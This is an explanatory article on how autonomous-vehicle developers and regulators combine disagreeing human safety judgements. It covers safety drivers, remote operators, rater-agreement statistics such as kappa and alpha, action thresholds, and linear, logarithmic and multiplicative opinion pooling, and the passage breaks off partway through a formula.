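# Combining conflicting human safety judgements into one decision for autonomous vehicles and similar systems

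## Whose safety judgements count, and where they enter the system

An autonomous vehicle is a car, lorry or bus that software drives for part or all of a trip. People supervise these vehicles, test them, label the recordings that developers train them on, and write the requirements for them. These people often disagree about whether a situation is dangerous and what the vehicle should do, but the vehicle can take only one action. Unless somebody chooses an aggregation rule (a fixed procedure that turns several people's judgements into one output), one person's judgement prevails by default. The same problem arises with aircraft and care robots, but most recent cases involve road vehicles.

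A judge here is anyone whose safety judgement is an input to the decision. That judgement may be an estimate of risk, a yes-or-no call on danger, or a ranking of possible manoeuvres.

### Who judges, and at what point

One person whose judgement counts is the safety driver, a trained person in a test or supervised vehicle who watches the automated driving and takes over when they judge it unsafe. Uber and the British start-up Wayve opened a public robotaxi service with safety drivers in London on 3 September 2026. It began with 15 cars, each carrying a driver with a private hire licence from Transport for London, the city's transport authority, according to Clark, in *Robo-taxis take to London streets*. The driver can grab the wheel or tap the brakes, according to Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver*.

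The law is part of the reason the cars still have a safety driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, notes that they run as private hire vehicles, which need a human driver, and that a separate permit route for driverless taxis, dating from May, has not been used. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), a law firm's commentary of 26 October, still treats the safety driver as a standard part of the service. Waymo, the Alphabet company that plans a rival service, told The National in March that "trained specialists" were operating its London cars (*Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads?*, 2026).

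When a safety driver takes over, their judgement enters the system within seconds and without prior review. The Straits Times reported in *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* that the operator briefly took back control at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration on 1 September. The aggregation rule in a takeover is that the safety driver's decision overrides the software's plan.

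Waymo's driverless cars in the United States have nobody aboard to do this. Their software can instead send a question to a remote operator, a person outside the vehicle who monitors it, answers its questions or directs it. On 12 January 2026, one of these cars correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software asked whether this was a school bus with active signals. A single remote operator in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", which led the car to drive on past the bus while the arms were still out. No crash followed. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

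Trained raters work much more slowly. They score recorded scenes, and developers use the scores as labels for training or testing driving software. For the benchmark *Drive-P2D* (2026), two annotators each rated the risk in a still image as a whole number from 1 to 5, based on how likely a collision was in the short term and how bad it would be. The label was the mean of the two scores, and scenes with a mean of 4.0 or more went into the high-risk set. A scene with scores of 3 and 5 therefore gets the same label as a scene that both annotators scored 4, and anyone who sees only the label can't tell whether the annotators disagreed.

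*nuReasoning* (2026) handled disputes differently. It had one expert review the draft labels and a second audit them independently, then dropped any case that stayed ambiguous. This presumably makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes some of the scenes that competent people cannot agree on, and vehicles will still encounter such scenes on the road.

The public's judgements enter through the requirements that a regulator sets before release, and rarely concern a particular manoeuvre. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the Department for Transport commissioned six workshops to find out what people make of that phrase. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues ran them with 84 participants in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in rural Norfolk. Participants wanted government rather than industry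 to set the benchmark, and they distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers. The team did not seek a representative sample, so the findings show which views exist but provide little evidence of how common they are. The government drew on the workshops and an earlier call for evidence to draft ten safety principles, which it put out for consultation in June as *Automated vehicles* (2026).

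A safety case is used to show that a vehicle meets its safety requirements. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides that main claim into smaller claims and ties each of them to evidence such as test results. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 and built it around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). An ethics assurance case has the same form, but its main claim is that the system's use is ethically acceptable. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, offer it as a way to turn ethical imperatives into design decisions. With either kind of case, somebody still has to judge what counts as acceptable.

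### One pedestrian, three estimates

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a parked van. A pedestrian, partly hidden behind the van and close to the kerb, may step into the road before the vehicle has passed. Three judges look at the scene and estimate the probability that she will step out as 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. The vehicle can slow down or continue.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it was travelling at 17 mph past a queue of five vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of the last vehicle in the queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), first mentions a remote operator after the impact, when the operator called the emergency services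 and later directed the car to the kerb. If that account is complete, the human judgements that shaped the car's behaviour before the collision were made well in advance.

Back to the three judges. The vehicle can go wrong in two ways. It can continue when she does step out, which is a missed hazard, at a cost of $C_{miss}$. Or it can slow when she stays where she is, which is a false alarm, at a cost of $C_{false}$. Each cost is the extra cost of the wrong action over the right one, so the right action counts as zero. If $p$ is the probability that she steps out, continuing has an expected cost of $p \times C_{miss}$ and slowing has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times C_{false}$. Slowing is the cheaper choice when

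$$p \times C_{miss} > (1-p) \times C_{false}$$

Moving the terms in $p$ to one side gives $p \times (C_{false} + C_{miss}) > C_{false}$, so the vehicle should slow whenever $p$ is above

$$p^{*} = \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

The action threshold $p^{*}$ is the probability of harm above which the system must act. It depends only on how bad a missed hazard is relative to a false alarm. If a missed hazard is nine times as bad, then $p^{*} = 1/(1+9) = 0.10$. The three estimates work out as follows, with the loss from one false alarm as the unit.

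| Judge's estimate | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of slowing | Cheaper action | Cost ratio at which the answer flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.98 | Continue | 49 to 1 |
| 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.92 | Continue | 11.5 to 1 |
| 0.30 | 2.70 | 0.70 | Slow | about 2.3 to 1 |

Two judges would continue and one would slow. The vehicle therefore continues under a majority vote but slows under a plain average of the three estimates (about 0.13), so the aggregation rule determines whether it slows for her.

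The last column shows how sensitive these answers are to the ratio. The judge at 0.08 says "continue" at nine to one but would say "slow" at twelve to one. Nine is only convenient for the arithmetic, and the right ratio is probably much higher for a vehicle moving fast enough to kill somebody. The formula also allows only two actions, but a real vehicle could slow slightly or move over in its lane.

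### What the judges disagree about

In the example, the judges disagree about a fact, whether the pedestrian will step out, and a few seconds later everybody will know the answer. More information can help resolve this kind of disagreement, such as a better camera angle, a slower approach that gives another second to look, or statistics on how often pedestrians step out from behind parked vans. When no more information is available, someone can still check each judge's calibration, which is how closely their past probability estimates matched how often the events happened. Pooling, which combines several probability estimates into one, also suits this kind of disagreement because the pooled estimate can be compared with a true answer.

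Some facts are much harder to judge from a road scene than others. For *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people labelled the same road images, and the researchers measured inter-rater agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.927 for whether a stop sign was present, 0.688 for traffic density, and only 0.325 for visibility. The low agreement on visibility is relevant to cases such as a half-hidden pedestrian, though two raters are too few to support much of a general claim.

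A factual dispute can also remain unresolved after the event. On a UK journalist's first ride in one of the London cars, the rear doors of a parked van seemed to swing open on a narrow side road. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded and the safety driver took control. Wayve later said it was confident that its software would have coped, as Eastern Eye reported in *Uber’s robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride*. The takeover removed the only direct way to check that claim. Engineers can replay such a scene in simulation, but the reliability of the answer depends on how accurately they simulate the van.

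Now suppose that all three judges agree on a probability of 0.08. They can still disagree about whether to slow down. A judge who thinks a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 0.10 and continues, while one who thinks it is nineteen times as bad has a threshold of 0.05 and slows. More data about pedestrians will not resolve this disagreement, and neither will averaging their probabilities, which are already the same. Someone with the standing to do so needs to decide, publicly and in advance, how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, gives that role to governments and authorities, which represent society's expectations about acceptable residual risk when they set standards and regulations.

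Regulators do this only in part. The draft principles in *Automated vehicles* call for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" on hazards, but this wording can't be converted into a value of $p^{*}$. The government considered a numerical target for safety outcomes and left it out, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether a fleet had met it. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful" as the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, and several of those against wanted a more ambitious standard. One respondent to the later call for evidence had the opposite worry, that very cautious automated driving might provoke aggressive driving from the humans around it, which is an argument that $C_{false}$ is bigger than it looks. Because there is no official number, the developer chooses the threshold, perhaps without writing it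 down.

The dispute over the Austin school buses looks like one about thresholds. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses were active, and Waymo refused. Both sides knew that the cars had been passing stopped buses. They may also have disagreed about a fact, which is how often it would happen again after the software update Waymo had announced in December. We can't tell from the refusal alone whether the dispute was about thresholds or about that fact.

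The same ambiguity affects every yes-or-no safety judgement. *Visionary Co-Driver* (2025) compares the warnings of a system that alerts human drivers to hazards with the opinion of human experts. It calls the system "aggressive" if it stayed silent where an expert wanted a warning, and "conservative" if it warned where the expert saw no need. Those words describe a threshold, but a system with the same threshold as the expert would earn the same labels if it put the probability lower or higher than the expert did. If judges answer only "slow" or "continue", their probability estimates and thresholds cannot be separated afterwards. Asking for the probability and the cost ratio as separate questions avoids this, but takes the judge more work.

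Disagreements about values concern whose risk matters more, and they arise when an action moves risk from one person to another. If a motorcyclist is close behind the vehicle in the example, braking protects the pedestrian but endangers the rider. The judges might agree on every probability and on how bad each injury would be, yet disagree on whether the vehicle should give more weight to the pedestrian's safety. This disagreement is not visible in the formula, because the single figure for $C_{false}$ includes the rider's possible injury at some weight, and whoever supplies the figure has chosen that weight.

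Published principles give some guidance, but they don't all agree. In research funded by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, members of the UK public held that all road users should have equal protection. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" and take particular care around those most at risk in a collision. One of Koopman and Widen's criteria for acceptable safety is that developers should limit any transfer of risk onto vulnerable populations. Equal protection could mean that each injury counts the same whoever suffers it, or that everyone ends up equally safe. The second meaning requires extra caution around pedestrians, because they have no bodywork to protect them.

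People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. Workshop participants in the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund project strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles must always obey the rules of the road. Survey respondents, faced with a choice between breaking a rule and causing a collision with injuries, wanted the vehicle to minimise harm. Sensor data can't resolve this disagreement, and an average of the two answers has no obvious meaning. A body accountable to the people who bear the risk should decide openly and write the decision down as a requirement, in an ethics assurance case or in a rulebook (a set of driving rules with a priority order that determines which rule gives way when they conflict).

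Who gets to judge also matters. In Csuvar and colleagues' workshops, many drivers thought that most people drive carefully and competently, while many non-drivers said they feel unsafe on the road. Safety drivers are all drivers themselves, and *Visionary Co-Driver* describes its experts by their years of driving experience. A panel chosen that way could agree perfectly and still leave out the views of people who don't drive.

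## How much people disagree about driving risk

The three judges put the half-hidden pedestrian's chance of stepping out at 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. If the threshold for slowing is 0.10, only the third would say "slow". If it is 0.01, all three would, and a researcher who recorded only their yes-or-no answers would report perfect agreement, even though their estimates differ by up to a factor of fifteen. The disagreement researchers find therefore depends partly on what they ask. It also depends on the statistic they use, and the most obvious one is badly misleading when danger is rare.

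### Why 97% agreement can be poor

Suppose two judges each label the same 1,000 driving clips as dangerous or safe. Their raw agreement is the share of clips they label the same way. Most driving is uneventful, so if both judges call nearly every clip safe, they will agree nearly all the time, even if they never spot the same hazard.

| | Judge B: dangerous | Judge B: safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
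| Judge A: dangerous | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Judge A: safe | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two judges agree on 5 + 965 = 970 clips, so raw agreement is 97%. But of the 35 clips that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 5. A third judge who marked all 1,000 clips safe without watching them would agree with Judge A on 980 clips (98%).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that the judges would reach by luck if each kept their own rate of flagging but scattered the flags at random:

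$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here each judge flags 2% of clips. By chance, they would both flag a clip with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 and both pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, which add up to a $p_e$ of 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.9700 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.235. The judge who never watched gets a kappa of zero.

Krippendorff's alpha does the same job by counting disagreements:

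$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. In the table they are 0.03 and about 0.0392, which gives an alpha of 0.235, the same as kappa to three decimal places. Alpha is more flexible than kappa. *PAGAN* (2019), which describes a tool for annotating emotion in video, uses alpha because it works with any number of raters and any type of data, even when some ratings are missing. On an ordered scale, such as risk from 1 to 5, alpha can also count 1 versus 5 as a worse disagreement than 4 versus 5. A negative alpha means the raters disagree systematically, more than they would by chance.

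The gap between raw and corrected agreement can be just as wide with real data. For *Depth-Weighted Detection of Behaviours of Risk in People with Dementia using Cameras* (2024), two research assistants watched care recordings and marked every episode of physical agitation. One marked 305 episodes and the other 383. Their raw agreement over time was 99%, but kappa and alpha were both 0.48. If they marked similar amounts of footage, those figures imply that they agreed on only about a third of the footage that either had marked. The team then counted an episode as risky if either assistant had marked it, which keeps more of the real episodes but also every false alarm.

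Kappa also has a defect, because it changes with how common danger is in the clips even when the judges are equally good. Suppose two judges each flag 90% of the truly dangerous clips and 2% of the safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the clips are dangerous, their raw agreement is 89% and kappa is 0.78. If one clip in a hundred is dangerous, raw agreement rises to 96% and kappa falls to 0.27. So a low kappa on ordinary driving and a high one on a collection of near misses might come from equally competent people. Comparing two agreement figures makes little sense without knowing how common danger was in each set. Raw percentages also need context. In the Reasonable Crowd data, where people chose between two ways of driving through a scene, agreement was 84%, but chance alone would produce around 50%.

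### Three engineers and 204 emergency stops

An automatic emergency braking system applies the brakes when it predicts a collision. The European Union has required one on newly registered cars since July 2024. To learn how often a system brakes unnecessarily, developers record its activations on real roads and often ask people to judge which were justified. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) measured how consistently people make these judgements.

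They ran a simplified braking system over drone recordings of real traffic, where it would have braked 358 times, mostly at intersections and roundabouts. They removed 108 events in which a road user left the recording too early and 46 with possible data errors, which left 204. Three labellers with a background in automotive engineering then watched a replay of each event from above. The labellers used a five-point scale to judge whether a driver would want an intervention, whether the situation was critical, whether a collision would have happened without braking, and whether the activation was correct overall.

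All three gave the same answer for 69% to 73% of events, depending on the question, and alpha ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. Betschinske and Peters use a convention in which an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 is acceptable and anything above 0.80 is strong. Alpha for the overall verdict was 0.697, which is only just acceptable for a label that engineers might treat as the truth when they decide whether a braking system works.

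Besides the subjectivity of the task, the researchers suggest missing visual context as a likely cause of the disagreement. The labellers saw boxes moving across a plan of the road, without the view from the driver's seat or the wider traffic flow, and with little sense of how the people around the car were reacting. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, much of the disagreement is about facts and could be resolved. But the researchers did not test it, which would have required showing similar labellers the same events with camera footage added.

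The study also points to two causes of disagreement that better footage might not fix, which are attention and how people use a scale. In 38 events the recorded boxes overlapped, which signals either a collision or a data error, and the labellers were told to report any overlap they saw. Individual labellers reported between 50% and 97% of these events, and there was one that all three missed. When judging whether the activation was correct, one labeller chose "neutral" or one of the "somewhat" answers in 32 cases, compared with 3 and 11 for the other two. Somebody who avoids the ends of a scale will seem to disagree with somebody who always picks them, even if they would make the same decision.

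People also differ on what "justified" braking means. Betschinske and Peters list three definitions in use: braking is justified if the user would expect it, if the situation was risky enough, or if a collision would otherwise have happened. Their automatic rule for the third definition replays the event as if the car had kept its acceleration constant along the path it actually took, and counts the braking as justified only if the car would then have hit something. When labellers saw the rule's verdicts, at least one of them was neutral or disagreed in 15 of the 168 cases it had classed as false alarms. In all 15, the car had closely passed a pedestrian, cyclist or other road user. Someone can accept that no collision would have followed and still want the car to brake, so the disagreement is about the threshold for braking, or about whether a frightening near miss counts as harm.

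The questionnaire could in principle separate these sources of disagreement, because it asked separately about the likely collision and the wish for an intervention. If people agreed on the first question but not the second, different thresholds would be the most likely explanation. But the paper lists the questions in one order in the text and another in the results, so readers cannot reliably match each alpha to its question. In any case, the three candidate values are within 0.07 of each other.

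The last question asked whether the labellers agreed with the rule's verdict. All three gave identical answers in 76% of events, the highest share in the study, but alpha was only 0.12. The published breakdown shows that all three answered "strongly agree" in 155 of the 204 events, which is also 76%, so every unanimous answer was "strongly agree". Alpha was low because, with so little variation in the answers, chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. The labellers mostly accepted the rule, although a reader who saw only the alpha would think they were deeply divided over it.

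### Strict raters and lenient raters

Some raters give low scores to everything. Few studies of driving risk separate this habit from other disagreement, but Deo and Trivedi (2018) did in *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*. Five raters, all with driving experience and a working knowledge of Tesla's Autopilot, watched 30-second clips of people behind the wheel of a Tesla that was driving itself on Californian freeways. For every two seconds of video, they scored the person's readiness to take over from the automation from 1 to 5. One rater rarely went above 3 and another mostly stayed between 3 and 5, but their scores tended to rise and fall together.

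Deo and Trivedi treated each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the clip, an effect of the rater's strictness, and a remainder. The variances of the last three are $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. They then calculated two versions of the intraclass correlation, a measure of how much of the variation in scores comes from the thing being scored:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad \text{absolute agreement} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

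Unlike consistency, absolute agreement is lower when some raters are stricter than others. On the 20 clips that all five people rated, consistency was 0.584 and absolute agreement was 0.415. With the total variance set to 1, the clip variance $\sigma_r^2$ is 0.415, and the clip and residual variances add up to 0.415/0.584 = 0.711. So about 42% of the variation came from the clips, 29% from differences in raters' strictness, and 30% from everything else (the shares are rounded).

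Replacing each score with the typical score at the same percentile of the whole panel's ratings removed the differences in strictness between raters. Absolute agreement rose to 0.582, while consistency barely changed. The reliability of the five-person average rose from 0.780 to 0.874.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the strict rater was strict. If she just reads "3" as "fine", nothing is lost. But she may think that a driver with a phone in one hand isn't ready enough, whatever the others think, and then the correction replaces her view of the threshold with the panel's average standard. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which is the case. The 30% remainder also mixes slips with considered opinions about particular drivers, which can't be separated when each rater gives only one final score per segment. Asking the same people to rate some clips again a week later would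 help, because their opinions should mostly stay the same, unlike their slips.

The same two raters can also agree well on one question and badly on another. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models*, the two raters agreed well on stop signs but badly on visibility. Calling someone a reliable rater therefore means little without saying what they are rating.

### Two thousand drivers and 105 motorway events

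Panels of three or five are too small to show how a population differs. In *Reading minds on the road*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited participants online and kept 2,164, mainly from Europe and all with driving licences. They simulated 105 motorway events from the viewpoint of someone in an automated car and cut each event into six-second clips. In these events, a vehicle ahead brakes hard, another merges in front and brakes, a vehicle in the next lane changes lane or abandons the change halfway, or the automated car itself joins a busy road. Each participant normally saw 16 events and, after each clip, rated how risky it seemed on a slider from 0 to 10. The final dataset has 141,628 ratings.

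The stage of the event explained the ratings best in all four types of scenario, with an effect size between 0.29 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting gap between the vehicles came next, at 0.05 to 0.32. Cruising speed and braking severity had real but tiny effects, never above about 0.02. In a separate analysis, He and colleagues found that a car travelling steadily alongside caused little alarm, while one whose sideways movement was hard to predict caused much more.

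These results help explain why one clip seems riskier than another, but not why people differ in how risky they find the same clip. The team plotted the spread of ratings and allowed for each participant's general tendency to score high or low, but did not investigate who the high and low scorers were. They name age and driving experience as known influences but left them for later work. The neural networks they trained predict the average participant's rating with a mean relative error below 3%. That is impressive, but it is compatible with any amount of disagreement around the average. A developer who used such a network to decide when the car should back off would be aggregating ratings by their mean, so a nervous passenger's view would count only as far as it moved the mean.

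The data cleaning may also have removed some of the disagreement that is of interest here. For each event, He and colleagues compared a participant's sequence of five or six ratings with the average sequence and discarded it if the correlation was below 0.3. They wanted to exclude people who weren't paying attention. As designed, 2,164 people rating 84 clips each would have produced about 182,000 ratings, and the final dataset is missing roughly 22% of them. People who scored high or low throughout could still pass the check, so differences in strictness remain in the data, but people who disagreed about which moment was dangerous could fail. Someone who found it more alarming to sit five metres behind another car at speed than to brake afterwards could be excluded in the same way as someone who moved the slider at random. Some of the discarded sequences were surely careless, but nobody can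 say how many reflected honest disagreement.

The slider also combines several things in one number. A rating of 8 might mean that a crash seemed likely, that it would have been terrible, or that the clip was unpleasant to watch. The study can detect differences in how alarmed people feel and tie them closely to what the vehicles were doing, but it can't separate differences in how likely people think a crash is from differences in how much they mind the risk.

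None of these teams set out to recruit safety drivers or remote operators. Companies already act on these people's judgements, so it would be very useful to know whether they judge the same scenes differently from ordinary drivers, and how much they differ among themselves. There seems to be no published comparison, though developers may well have the data, and a wider search of research on driver training might find something. Experience probably matters. Betschinske and Peters cite work by Crundall in which hazard prediction distinguished novice drivers from experienced ones. But that doesn't show what a few weeks of safety-driver training adds, and experience at the wheel may matter less for remote operators, who see the road through cameras.

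People may also judge automated vehicles by different standards. *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception* (2022) cites a finding that people decide whether to trust an automated vehicle by comparing it with their own perceived driving ability, not with the average driver. If so, a confident driver and an anxious one could agree on how risky a manoeuvre is and still disagree about whether the vehicle should be allowed to do it.

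### Who should carry the risk

The studies described so far all asked people to assess a situation. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how a vehicle should share out risk between road users. Participants set the sideways position of an automated car in traffic. Moving the car away from a cyclist on one side brought it closer to whoever was on the other, so reducing one road user's risk increased another's.

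One principle for choosing a position is to minimise the probability of any accident. In all eight countries, the vast majority of participants departed from this principle by also considering how severe an accident would be. Suppose that a small shift away from the cyclist cuts the probability of hitting her by 0.001 but raises the probability of hitting a car on the other side by 0.002. The shift makes an accident more likely overall, so the principle rules it out. But if hitting the cyclist would be five times as bad as hitting the car, the expected harm changes by 0.002 − 5 × 0.001 = −0.003, and the shift is worth making.

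Krügel and Uhl report that participants in different countries weighed probability against severity in much the same way. No country's participants gave cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability justified. This finding is relevant to the dispute over what "equal protection" for all road users should mean. Participants seem to have moved away from the cyclist because a collision would hurt her more, not because they thought cyclists deserve priority as a group.

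In thought experiments where a crash is certain and the car must choose a victim, people tend to want other people's cars to minimise deaths but their own car to protect them. Krügel and Uhl did not find this well-known conflict in everyday traffic situations, where the stakes are small changes in risk. They conclude that a global consensus will be easier to reach on everyday risk than on crashes. That conclusion seems right, though limited, and it is a reason not to use answers to crash dilemmas, such as the Moral Machine data, as a guide to ordinary driving.

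Any three judges may still disagree, because two countries can have the same average while the people within each differ a great deal. People who weigh both probability and severity can also give them different weights. In the example above, the shift is worth making only if hitting the cyclist is more than twice as bad as hitting the car. A person who puts the ratio at 1.5 stays where they are and a person who puts it at 5 moves over, though both reject the simple principle. We can infer people's values from the positions they choose only if they all have the same probabilities in mind. Otherwise, someone may leave the cyclist more room either because they care more about severity or because they think she is more likely to wobble.

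Researchers who interviewed automated-vehicle experts reported in 2025 that the experts were also divided on life-and-death choices. Interviews are a poor way to find out how common each opinion is, but they let researchers ask for the reasons behind it. Researchers can then distinguish an expert who rejects a principle from one who accepts it but doubts that a vehicle's sensors could ever support it.

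## Combining risk estimates into one probability

The vehicle needs one number to compare with its action threshold of 0.10, but the three judges' estimates for the half-hidden pedestrian are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew argue that no single method works for every occasion. For a vehicle, the choice depends mainly on how good each judge is and how much evidence they share, and nobody can work out either from the three estimates alone.

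### Two kinds of average

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. If judge $i$ gives probability $p_i$ and has weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, then

$$p_{lin} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

With equal weights this is (0.02 + 0.08 + 0.30)/3, or about 0.133.

The logarithmic pool averages odds instead. The odds of an event are $o = p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.30 has odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. The pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the judges' odds and turns the result back into a probability:

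$$o_{log} = \prod_i o_i^{\,w_i} \qquad p_{log} = \frac{o_{log}}{1 + o_{log}}$$

The three odds are 0.0204, 0.0870 and 0.4286. The cube root of their product is 0.0913, which gives a probability of about 0.084. So the vehicle slows under the linear pool and continues under the logarithmic pool.

For these estimates, the two pools lead to different actions only if a missed hazard is between 6.5 and about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, the vehicle slows under both pools, so the choice of pool might not matter here at high speed.

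The choice of pool matters more when one judge is very confident. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5, which have a logarithmic pool of about 0.03 and a plain average of 0.25. If the first of the three judges lowered her estimate from 0.02 to 0.0001, the linear pool would fall only from 0.133 to 0.127, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.084 to 0.015. An estimate of exactly zero would make the logarithmic pool zero whatever the other judges thought. A developer who uses the logarithmic pool for safety decisions therefore needs to set a minimum estimate, such as 0.001, and the choice of minimum will affect some results.

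Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss keeping a range instead of a single number. Here the range would be 0.02 to 0.30, which includes the threshold, so the vehicle would still need another rule to choose an action. If it slowed whenever the top of the range was above the threshold, the highest estimate alone would determine whether it slowed.

### What each pool preserves

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares pools by their properties. Both of these pools preserve unanimity, so if every judge says 0.08, the result is 0.08.

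The linear pool also gives the same answer however a form divides up the outcomes. For example, the pooled probability that a pedestrian will enter the road is the same whether the form asks about that directly or asks separately about walking out and running out. Statisticians call this property marginalisation, and the logarithmic pool lacks it.

| | Walks out | Runs out | Steps out (total) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
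| Judge 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Judge 2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Judge 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Linear pool | 0.0433 | 0.0900 | 0.1333 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.0356 | 0.0318 | 0.0674 |

With three outcomes (walking out, running out and staying put), the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the judges' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. The pooled chance of stepping out falls from 0.084 to 0.067, although no judge has changed their estimates. Splitting a danger into finer categories can lower its logarithmically pooled probability but never raise it, so a form that lists more ways for things to go wrong can make the same scene look safer.

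A different advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it agrees with Bayesian updating. Suppose a second camera shows the pedestrian looking away from the traffic, and everyone accepts that this is three times as likely if she is about to step out as if she is not. Each judge can multiply their odds by three before pooling, or somebody can multiply the pooled odds by three afterwards. The logarithmic pool gives 0.215 either way. The linear pool gives 0.276 if the judges update first and 0.316 if the update comes last, so its result would depend on which message reached the vehicle first. Dietrich and List worry that somebody could exploit this deliberately, influencing the group by choosing when to release information.

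With more than two outcomes, no pool preserves unanimity and marginalisation and also agrees with Bayesian updating, unless it copies one judge's probabilities. Dietrich and List cite proofs by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway that only linear pools preserve both unanimity and marginalisation in this case. Linear pools don't agree with Bayesian updating unless one judge has all the weight.

Some statisticians think these tests are too strict. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Lindley and others objected that a pooled probability is not any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) even treats marginalisation as a defect. In its example, two professors are asked both whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California and whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one professor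 takes the extraterrestrial idea seriously, that professor's answer about the address deserves no weight either, but pooling the address answers alone leaves out this evidence. Similarly, a judge who thinks that the parked van is moving has probably misread the scene, so her estimate for the pedestrian deserves less weight.

A vehicle receives new sensor data constantly, so a pooling rule that agrees with Bayesian updating seems more useful than one that agrees with marginalisation. The two requirements don't conflict if the form asks only whether the pedestrian will step out, because that question has just two outcomes. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent people's opinions, but not as the best use of their evidence.

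### Shared evidence and separate evidence

Suppose pedestrians at this kind of kerb step out 2% of the time, and all three judges know this. Each judge then notices something that multiplies the odds by four, which raises their estimate to a probability of 0.075. Both pools also give 0.075, so the vehicle continues.

If all three noticed the same glance at the road, 0.075 is correct. But suppose one saw the glance, another saw a friend waving from the opposite pavement, and the third saw a bus arriving at the stop across the road. If these clues are independent, someone who knew all three would multiply the odds by four for each clue, which gives odds of 0.0204 × 64 = 1.31, or a probability of 0.57. The vehicle should clearly slow down. Averaging the estimates cannot produce this result, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates.

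Dietrich and List describe a multiplicative pool for judges with separate evidence. If $o_0$ is the odds at the base rate that all the judges started from, then

$$o_{mult} = o_0 \prod_i \frac{o_i}{o_0}$$

This amounts to starting at the base rate and updating on each judge's estimate in turn, as if each were new evidence. If all three judges saw the same glance, the pool counts it three times and gives 0.57 instead of the correct 0.075. Judges on real panels usually share some of their evidence but not all of it. For example, safety drivers who watch the same clip may notice different parts of it.

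A full solution would treat the estimates as data and model how likely each combination of estimates is when the pedestrian will step out and when she won't. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find such a detailed model and agree on it.

A simpler approach is to average the estimates and then move the result further from the base rate, which forecasters call extremising. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts doesn't combine the forecasters' information. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives another reason why averages aren't extreme enough. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end tend to push the average towards 0.5. The median doesn't have this problem.

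For $n$ judges, one formula covers the logarithmic pool, the multiplicative pool and everything in between:

$$o = o_0 \left( \prod_i \frac{o_i}{o_0} \right)^{a/n}$$

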